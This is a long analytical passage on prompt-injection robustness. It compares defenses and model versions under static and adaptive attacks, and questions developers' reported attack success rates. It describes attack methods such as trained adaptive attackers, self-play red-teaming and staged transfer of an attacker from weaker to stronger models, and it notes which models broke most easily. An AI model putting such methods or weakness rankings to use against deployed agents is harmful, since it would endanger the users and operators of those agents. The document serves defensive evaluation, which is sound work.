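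A developer who chooses a defense by its results against fixed attacks may pick the one that an independent adaptive attacker breaks more often. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to treat a clean prompt and an attacked one alike: BCT, which trains on the model's outputs, and ACT, which trains on its internal activity. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. An attacker trained against each defense succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. The adaptive attacks used another benchmark, which may explain part of the reversal, and on a different model BCT did better under adaptive attack.

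Outsiders can run such a check without being experts. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, AI coding assistants read the code of three published defenses and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by as much as 50% to 60%. However, a general attacker can still miss weaknesses. In a test that *AutoPI* cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one technique.

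Attacks written after a defense's release are the best protection against leaks, because a frozen version of the defense cannot have been trained on them. The time-ordered tests in the previous section use this principle.

### Training that covers too few strategies

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defenses, using AgentDojo and the small model Qwen3-4B. The comparison used the most successful attack of each kind against each defense. The average attack success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

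That comparison isn't entirely fair. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the researchers chose because a simple attack had already worked on them against the undefended model. We can check how much this mattered by comparing the two types of attack on the undefended model. The next table averages the ASR over the attacks of each type instead of taking the highest.

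| Defense | Five static attacks | Six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

With no defense, the two averages are almost the same, so the choice of cases probably doesn't explain the large rises further down. PIGuard stopped nine tenths of the static attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it made no difference against the adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign kept much more of its protection. Prompt Sandwiching halved the ASR in both tests. Overfitting would produce rises like these, but an attacker who adapts to a defense would weaken it somewhat even without overfitting. With 40 cases, small differences in the last column mean little.

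He and colleagues give two explanations. First, most of these defenses check whether text resembles an injection, so an attacker can keep the same goal and change how the text looks. Second, developers have often trained models on a handful of handwritten attack templates. An obvious improvement is to have an attack program generate more, but a program rewarded only for success tends to find one trick that works and repeat it with small changes. The model then trains on thousands of attacks that use only a few strategies.

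To test this, the researchers added attacks from such a program to a model's training. The attacks clustered around two templates. The ASR then rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on one family of attacks unseen in training. *AutoPI* cites this rise as evidence against narrow training, but it was only 21 extra successes in 420 cases. If the results are independent, the confidence interval for the change is about −1 to +11 points. The average ASR across all five unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the ASR under an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Narrow training therefore helped against most new attacks, but not evenly.

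They address this by rewarding the attack program for variety as well as success. A language model describes the strategy behind each new attack, and the program gets a higher reward when previously recorded strategies explain the attack poorly. The researchers then trained new defenders on attacks from successive stages of each run and tested them on an unseen family of attacks. Without the reward for variety, the ASR rose from 20% for the first defender to 25% for the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The final results differ by only 5 points, and the run with the reward started much worse, so this is weak evidence that variety caused the improvement.

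The finished defense, RETA, also makes the model explain how each action follows from the user's request. Its average ASR was 2.9% against both the static and the adaptive attacks, while five of the seven other defenses showed a gap between the two. In a separate comparison, a model trained only on static attacks had an ASR of 50.0% against the adaptive search. Training on the generated attacks cut this to 17.5%, and the full method cut it to 7.5%. These differences are large even with only 40 cases. But the same team built RETA and ran all the attacks, and the history of image defenses is a good reason to wait for outsiders to test it.

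Counting the attack methods that still work can show that a defense's gains are narrow, which the ASR alone can miss. *AutoPI* reports how many of 34 known techniques succeed at least once. It also cites results from another attack program, in which PIGuard lowered the ASR more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked. When the ASR falls but the number of working methods doesn't, it suggests that the defense blocks the common attacks but leaves many others available.

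### Defenses that work on some benchmarks only

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs the same defenses on many benchmarks. The table shows some of its results, all with fixed attacks. OPI and SEP use general language tasks such as summarizing, and the other three benchmarks involve agents. PISanitizer and PromptArmor try to remove injections from incoming text, and the last three defenses are detectors.

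| Defense | OPI | SEP | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| Data Sentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |

PISanitizer looked like a near-complete solution on the first four benchmarks but did nothing on WASP, which uses web pages. PromptArmor worked on two of the agent benchmarks but barely at all on SEP. Data Sentinel stopped every attack on OPI and almost none on AgentDyn. Several researchers built both Data Sentinel and OPI, but the other two detectors did equally well on OPI.

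These differences show that one benchmark can't support a general claim, but they don't prove overfitting. They could also arise because the underlying language model changed between some benchmarks, or because a defense is unsuited to certain tasks. In another test, Geng and colleagues kept the model and the attack method the same and changed the material. PromptGuard and PIGuard both had an ASR of 0% on short passages from a question-answering dataset, but 83% and 72%, respectively, on long government reports. The detectors might have done worse on the reports because their developers trained them on short texts, which would be a form of overfitting, or because a planted passage is harder to find in a long document.

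The platform also includes an adaptive attack, which rewrites an injection in ten styles and then revises it according to how the defense responded. PISanitizer's average ASR over 13 datasets was 4% against a standard fixed attack and 86% against the adaptive one. Without a defense, the averages were 72% and 99%, so PISanitizer lost most of its advantage under the adaptive attack. The result is more credible because PISanitizer is the researchers' own earlier work.

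### Did OpenAI's gains hold against outside attackers?

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to avoid narrow training. *GPT-Red* describes a method called self-play, which trains an attacker and several defenders at the same time:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries out texts on the defender, sees the responses and submits its best one.
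3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.
5. Training updates both, and the process repeats.

As the defenders learn to resist one strategy, the attacker has to find another. Using many defenders also keeps the attacks varied, whereas with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and checked for overfitting in several ways.

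| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The scenarios | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks from datasets left out of training | The attacks or the tasks | The model resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking scenarios from Gray Swan's Arena | The scenarios | Less than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the Arena | The attackers and the scenarios | None succeeded |

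These are better checks than most developers publish. For one of them, OpenAI kept all coding-agent tasks out of the injection training. It also trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, which makes the test harder. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks in at least three of these tests, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's work. The human attacks came from outside, but people wrote them for older models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-Red*, people also broke only 13% of the scenarios on the earlier GPT-5.1, while GPT-Red broke 84%.

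An outside team has since trained a small open model to attack two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Climbing the Hill*). Training directly against them failed because no early attack succeeded, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The established methods PISmith and RL-Hammer both ended with an ASR of 0%. The team then trained the attacker against the weaker GPT-5 nano, moved it to Luna once some of its attacks worked there, and finally moved it to Terra.

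| Target | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average ASR | Outside attacker, one attempt | Outside attacker, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% |

OpenAI's figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two sets of tests used different scenarios, and the outside attacker had practiced on both models. Yin and colleagues also set the models to medium reasoning, while OpenAI used roughly high reasoning. Even so, gaps this large show that OpenAI's rates are a poor guide to what a determined outsider can achieve. OpenAI's tests found Luna and Terra about equally resistant, but the outside attacker found Luna much easier to break.

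The zeros also show that the independent-attacker check can miss weaknesses. A tester who had used only PISmith and RL-Hammer would have reported that GPT-5.6's gains held up perfectly. The attacker's success depended heavily on the order of training. When the team skipped Luna and went straight from GPT-5 nano to Terra, the ASR within ten attempts was 1.6% instead of 45.0%. The finished attacker also succeeded on 47.3% of test cases against GPT-6 Luna within ten attempts, without any training against that model.

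None of this shows whether GPT-5.6 is better than its predecessors, because Yin and colleagues did not report results for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.1. *Divide and Inject* (2026) helps with that comparison because it ran an adaptive attack on both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Environment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 66.7% | 37.0% |
| GitHub | 44.4% | 7.4% |
| Slack | 37.0% | 0% |

Judging by the percentages, each environment probably had 27 test cases. If so, the attacker succeeded 40 times out of 81 against GPT-5.1 and 12 times out of 81 against Luna. That difference is far too large to be luck, so at least some of the improvement carried over to an attacker that OpenAI had not used. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because the models differ in many other ways.

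The improvement also looks smaller outside the training loop than inside it. ASR fell by about 70% in *Divide and Inject*, but by about 96% (from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 to 4.1% for GPT-5.6) on a class of direct injections that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. Partial overfitting would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between direct and indirect injections. A proper test would train Yin and colleagues' attacker separately against GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 with the same budget, run GPT-Red on the same scenarios, and compare how much ASR fell under each attacker.

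## What the published results from 2024 to 2026 support

Most of the developers' comparisons between versions date from 2026, and nearly all of them suggest that defenses are improving. Researchers had already published AgentDojo in 2024, and Google compared two generations of Gemini in 2025, so VentureBeat exaggerated when it wrote in February 2026 that for years nobody had quantified the risk of prompt injection.

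The table shows the main results. Anthropic's figures are for models with extended thinking on. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its models resist, so its attack success rates (ASRs) here are 100% minus that share. Its July figures come from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its September figures from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Connectors link a model to outside services such as email.

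| Developer and test | Published | Attacker | Attempts counted | Safeguards | ASR, older and newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, email | 2025 | Search guided by a language model | One, after practice elsewhere | None | Gemini 2.0: 99.8%; Gemini 2.5: 53.6% |
| OpenAI, connectors | July 2026 | Known attacks | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.1: 35.1%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.0% |
| OpenAI, search and function calling | July 2026 | Stronger versions of known attacks | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.1: 57.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 9.0% |
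| Anthropic, coding | July 2026 | Shade, tuned on earlier models | Average of 200 per scenario | None | Opus 4.8: 7.03%; Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Anthropic, computer use | July 2026 | Shade, tuned on the test cases | Average of 200 per scenario | None | Opus 4.8: 7.14%; Opus 5: 0.54% |
| Anthropic, browser | July 2026 | Professional red-teamers | Average of 10 per scenario | None | Opus 4.8: 31.5%; Opus 5: 3.70% |
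| Anthropic, browser | July 2026 | Professional red-teamers | Average of 10 per scenario | Auto mode | Opus 4.8: 0.08%; Opus 5: 0% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark (1,130 attacks) | July 2026 | Competition participants | Success within 15 | None | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | September 2026 | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%; GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
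| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark (1,810 attacks) | September 2026 | Competition participants | Success within 15 | On for Astra, not stated for Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Google, made-up tools | November 2026 | Swarm of Gemini 4 Argon agents | Success within 150 | Off | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 66%; Gemini 4 Argon: 13% |

Each pair of results comes from a single document, but the developer may not have retested the older version. Anthropic gave the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser in May, as reported by VentureBeat, and in July, so it probably reused the May result. OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol also matches the figure TechRepublic reported in August. Reusing a result is fine when the attacks are fixed, but an adaptive attacker may have changed since the older version was tested.

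### How far the Opus 5 results support Anthropic's claim

Anthropic concluded in July that Opus 5 was its most robust Opus model for coding, tool use, computer use and browsing. The next table shows the results of the three tests that Anthropic ran on its own scenarios without safeguards.

| Test | Thinking | ASR, Opus 4.8 | ASR, Opus 5 | Scenarios broken, Opus 4.8 | Scenarios broken, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
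| Coding | On | 7.03% | 0.56% | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Off | 17.44% | 0.41% | 38 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use | On | 7.14% | 0.54% | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Off | 6.21% | 0.39% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | On | 31.5% | 3.70% | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Off | 17.8% | 4.30% | 60 of 129 | 15 of 129 |

The evidence is weakest for coding with thinking on. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. About 560 of 8,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, or 24 per broken scenario. Against Opus 5, about 45 of 8,000 succeeded, or between three and four per broken scenario. Attacks on Opus 5 are much less reliable, which is an obstacle for an attacker who gets only one or two chances, but an attacker who can try each scenario 200 times still breaks a third of them.

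The fall from 23 broken scenarios on Opus 4.8 to 13 on Opus 5 could be due to chance. By McNemar's test, it is significant only if the attacker succeeded on Opus 5 in at most five scenarios where it had failed on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic doesn't publish the per-scenario results needed to check this. With thinking off, the fall from 38 to 8 is far too large to be due to chance.

The improvement is also hard to interpret because Gray Swan's Shade had been tuned on the same 40 scenarios but against an earlier set of models. Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all had attack success rates between 0.3% and 0.6% with thinking on. Better training could explain these low rates, but so could attacks fitted to Opus 4.8 and its predecessors. Anthropic doesn't name the models used for tuning. Tuning Shade against Opus 5 itself would show how much of the twelvefold fall remains.

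Outdated attacks are a less likely explanation for the computer-use results. Anthropic says the attacker optimized directly against those test cases and doesn't mention any transfer from older models. But the test has only 14 scenarios. With thinking on, attacks succeeded in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5. That drop is statistically significant only if the one scenario was among the seven.

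The browser test gives the best evidence of progress. A fall from 81 broken scenarios to 11 would be statistically significant no matter how the individual scenarios changed, and the ASR and the number of broken scenarios fell by similar factors. Anthropic also kept these environments out of training. The main limit is that the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario, so the test can't show how Opus 5 would do against a more persistent attacker.

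Anthropic published these results before it had any from a bug bounty on Opus 5. For earlier models, it had reported on live events in which people attacked the newest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5. Without those results, it is unclear whether people who had time to study Opus 5 could find attacks that earlier testing missed, though the gap doesn't count against the model.

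Users may also benefit less than these figures suggest, because the figures exclude the safeguards. With auto mode on, the number of broken browser scenarios fell from one to zero, which is no evidence of a difference between the models. Anthropic's Cowork product runs the filters that inspect incoming text even when auto mode is off. But Anthropic doesn't report browser results for those filters alone, so people who use Cowork without auto mode can't look up the ASR for their configuration.

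### Robust in one product and weak in another

A model that is robust in one kind of task may not be robust in another. This table compares four Claude models with thinking on and no safeguards. The first three columns are averages over all attempts, and the last is the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
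| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |

Mythos 5 was almost as resistant as Sonnet 5 in coding, but nearly as easy to attack as Opus 4.8 in the browser, where red-teamers successfully attacked it in 71 of 129 scenarios. At launch, Anthropic accurately reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But a customer who chose it for browsing because of that result would have relied heavily on the safeguards around it.

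Sonnet 5 has the opposite profile, with the lowest ASR of the four in the browser and the highest on Gray Swan's benchmark. The claim that Opus 5 was an improvement therefore depends on comparing it with Opus 4.8. Its browser ASR was four times that of Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, although the number of broken scenarios was about the same (11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5).

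Adding the figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's May system card gives a browser comparison for three product lines. The May and July figures for Opus 4.8 match, so the test probably didn't change.

| Product line | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Sonnet 5: 0.93% |
| Opus | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| Mythos | Mythos Preview: 5.9% | Mythos 5: 29.7% |

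Sonnet's attack success rate (ASR) fell more than fiftyfold, but Mythos's rose fivefold. Whatever made Mythos Preview resistant in the browser did not carry over to its successor. A new generation therefore does not always keep the security of the last, although the Sonnet and Opus lines alone might suggest that it does.

### OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's disagree

GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, with Sol the largest and Luna the smallest. OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's benchmark rank them very differently.

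| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, search and function calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection by GPT-Red | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, had the least success against Luna and the most against Sol, while the human attacks from Gray Swan's competition produced the reverse order. Yin and colleagues' attacker, which was independent of OpenAI, also broke Luna much more easily than Terra. OpenAI had trained all three models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the small differences in GPT-Red's results may be a poor guide to how the models compare against other attackers. A developer choosing between Sol and Luna for an agent that reads strangers' email should give more weight to Gray Swan's ranking.

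Results on the same benchmark raise doubts about how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had reported that GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from one model to the next, ending below 4% for GPT-5.6. But in Anthropic's run of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Overfitting would produce this pattern, in which a model improves against the attacker used in training but barely improves against human attacks.

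Anthropic ran that comparison, and it competes with the other companies whose models it tested. It tested those models through their public services, which may include safeguards that differ between models. The benchmark also has only 28 scenarios, so the measured difference could easily be off by several points in either direction.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, provides better evidence that OpenAI's training works against outside attackers. GPT-Red's attack success rate fell to 0.21% on Astra, and the success rate of Gray Swan's human attacks fell from 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% on Astra. Safeguards may explain part of the drop for human attacks, because OpenAI says they were enabled in the tested version of Astra but doesn't say whether they were enabled for Sol.

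Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set was larger and included some attacks from April. It was probably also harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 27.0% on it and 20.0% on Anthropic's. Linking the two sets through Sol's odds, as with any replaced benchmark, gives Astra about 5.9% on Anthropic's set, which is close to Opus 4.8 and about three times the figure for Opus 5. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Sol ran with the same settings both times and that Astra's advantage over Sol would be the same on both sets.

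OpenAI's cheaper models seem to have improved less. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in an October test, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If OpenAI used the same GPT-Red test as before, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 0.21% for Astra, released a month before GPT-6 Sol.

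### Series that cover three or more versions

A comparison of two versions can suggest improvement only because the older one was unusually bad. A longer series is less prone to this problem, and four of the published tests cover at least four versions of a product line.

| Series | Versions | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, connectors | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 35.1%, 2.9%, 0.2%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
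| OpenAI, search and function calling | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 Sol | 57.7%, 43.2%, 30.3%, 9.0% |
| Anthropic, computer use | Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8, 5 | 28.0%, 17.8%, 7.14%, 0.54% |
| Google, made-up tools | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash, 4 Argon | 97%, 69%, 66%, 13% |

OpenAI's two series are the easiest to follow because one table in the GPT-5.6 card covers every version. They also have the weakest attackers, since the tests use known attacks, which developers can train against. The connectors test stopped being informative after GPT-5.4. The search test has no result for GPT-5.5, so the fall from 30.3% to 9.0% may have happened before GPT-5.6. An earlier fall would fit Gray Swan's finding that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally easy to attack. OpenAI dropped both tests in September because recent models had saturated them.

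Tracking computer-use results over time requires combining several Anthropic publications. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although the two models had different attack success rates for a single attempt. That share fell to 50% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for Opus 5. The trend is encouraging, but nothing published rules out a change in the attacker between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

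In Anthropic's coding tests, the Shade attacker had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7% against Opus 4.5 with thinking off. VentureBeat reported that it then failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, even without safeguards. The ASR was 17.44% for Opus 4.8, again with thinking off, and 0.41% for Opus 5. The rise between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is more likely to mean that Shade became much stronger than that the models became much easier to attack. If so, the zero for Opus 4.6 mainly reflected a weak attacker.

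Google's series is the best evidence of a trend. Kurakin and colleagues ran one strong attacker against all four models under the same rules, so the fall from 97% to 13% can't be due to a change in attacker. But the series covers only models without filters and an attacker with harmless goals.

### What each developer discloses

Anthropic gives the most detail about individual products. For each type of agent, the Opus 5 card lists the ASR and the number of broken scenarios, usually with thinking on and off and with and without safeguards. Readers can therefore see that, with thinking on, the ASR for coding fell much more steeply than the number of broken scenarios. They can't run a paired comparison, because Anthropic doesn't say which scenarios broke.

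OpenAI used to disclose much less. According to VentureBeat, its card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 card in August, almost a month after that model's release, and included an outside benchmark for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI doesn't report how many scenarios GPT-Red broke.

OpenAI describes the GPT-Red rate as the number of successful attackers divided by the number of queries to the defending model. If each attacker made ten queries, a rate of 3.77% would mean that nearly 38% of the attackers succeeded. OpenAI doesn't give the number of queries per attacker, so its 3.77% and Anthropic's 3.70% for Opus 5 in the browser may reflect very different levels of security.

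Google's most useful disclosures are research papers that describe the attackers in detail and report how well several generations of Gemini resisted them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this as fully. But Google's tests left out the filters that its products have, so the papers don't show how well Gmail resists attacks.

The only current result here for Meta comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which found that 16.5% of attacks on Meta's Muse Spark succeeded within 15 attempts. That was the lowest rate among the non-Anthropic models in that comparison. There is no result for an earlier Meta model on the same test, so this one doesn't show whether Meta is improving.

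In these cards, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports attack success rates alongside the share of ordinary tasks that the same configuration completes, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work auto mode, for example, also blocks.

### The case that models have become much harder to attack

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) gave the optimistic reading in the title of a blog post about the system card, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The evidence for that claim is good. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every test without safeguards, and the browser result can't plausibly be due to chance.

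Good evidence also supports the broader claim that the best models are harder to attack than those of a year earlier. Three developers have reported large improvements in tests using people, search programs and trained attackers. Some evidence comes from outside the companies. For example, the adaptive attack in *Divide and Inject* succeeded far less often against GPT-5.6 Luna than against GPT-5.1. Many of the improvements also appear with the safeguards off, so better filters can't explain them.

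One reason for optimism is that real attackers usually lack the practice and the many attempts these tests allow, as Anthropic points out. A model that withstands 200 attempts by Shade in most scenarios should be safer still against an unpractised attacker who sends one email.

Auto mode mostly explains why no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Mythos 5 also had zero successes with auto mode on, even though red-teamers had broken more than half the scenarios without it, and Opus 4.8 had come within one scenario of the same result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the Opus 5 result and goes further than this evidence allows.

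It is also unclear how well auto mode would hold up against attackers who prepare for it. Anthropic says that the attackers in its tests refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but it does not say whether they could do so with auto mode on. Filters such as PIGuard have looked perfect in static tests and then often failed against an adaptive attacker.

New releases are also not always safer than the ones before them. Mythos 5 was much easier to attack in the browser than Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no clear improvement on GPT-5.5 against human attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November tests of GPT-6.2 found regressions in resistance to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, but these regressions are another case where security training did not fully carry over to the next model.

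### The case that the tests hide remaining weaknesses

The pessimistic reading rests on cases where much worse results followed a nearly perfect score. Shade never broke Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's first computer-use test with thinking on, but a stronger version of Shade then broke 78.6% of the scenarios. Opus 4.6 had a perfect result in coding, but the next Opus model in the published results failed in 38 of 40 scenarios with thinking off. Established attack programs never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but a better one that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded 69.6% of the time on the first attempt. In each case, testers who took the first result at face value would have badly overestimated the model's security.

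Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the same point with Google's models. Only the strongest of their four Gemini attackers broke any scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries.

Willison's objection that an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through would apply even if every test were accurate. In coding, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was only 0.56%, but the attacker still broke 13 of 40 scenarios. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. According to The Decoder, the company said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

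This evidence suggests that a low ASR on a familiar test is a poor guide to what a strong attacker can do, and it supports Willison's advice not to use an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. But Google's strongest attacker broke 97% of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 13% on Gemini 4 Argon, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the progress is an illusion. If saturated tests were hiding a complete lack of progress, that attacker should have broken both models about as easily.

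The equivalent evidence for Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker, because neither has published a test in which an attacker trains separately against the old and new versions with the same budget. Their best results, the browser test for Opus 5 and Gray Swan's benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, make it likely that the newer models would also do better in such a test. They don't show how much better, and a tenfold improvement against familiar attacks could easily be only twofold against an attacker who has studied the new model.
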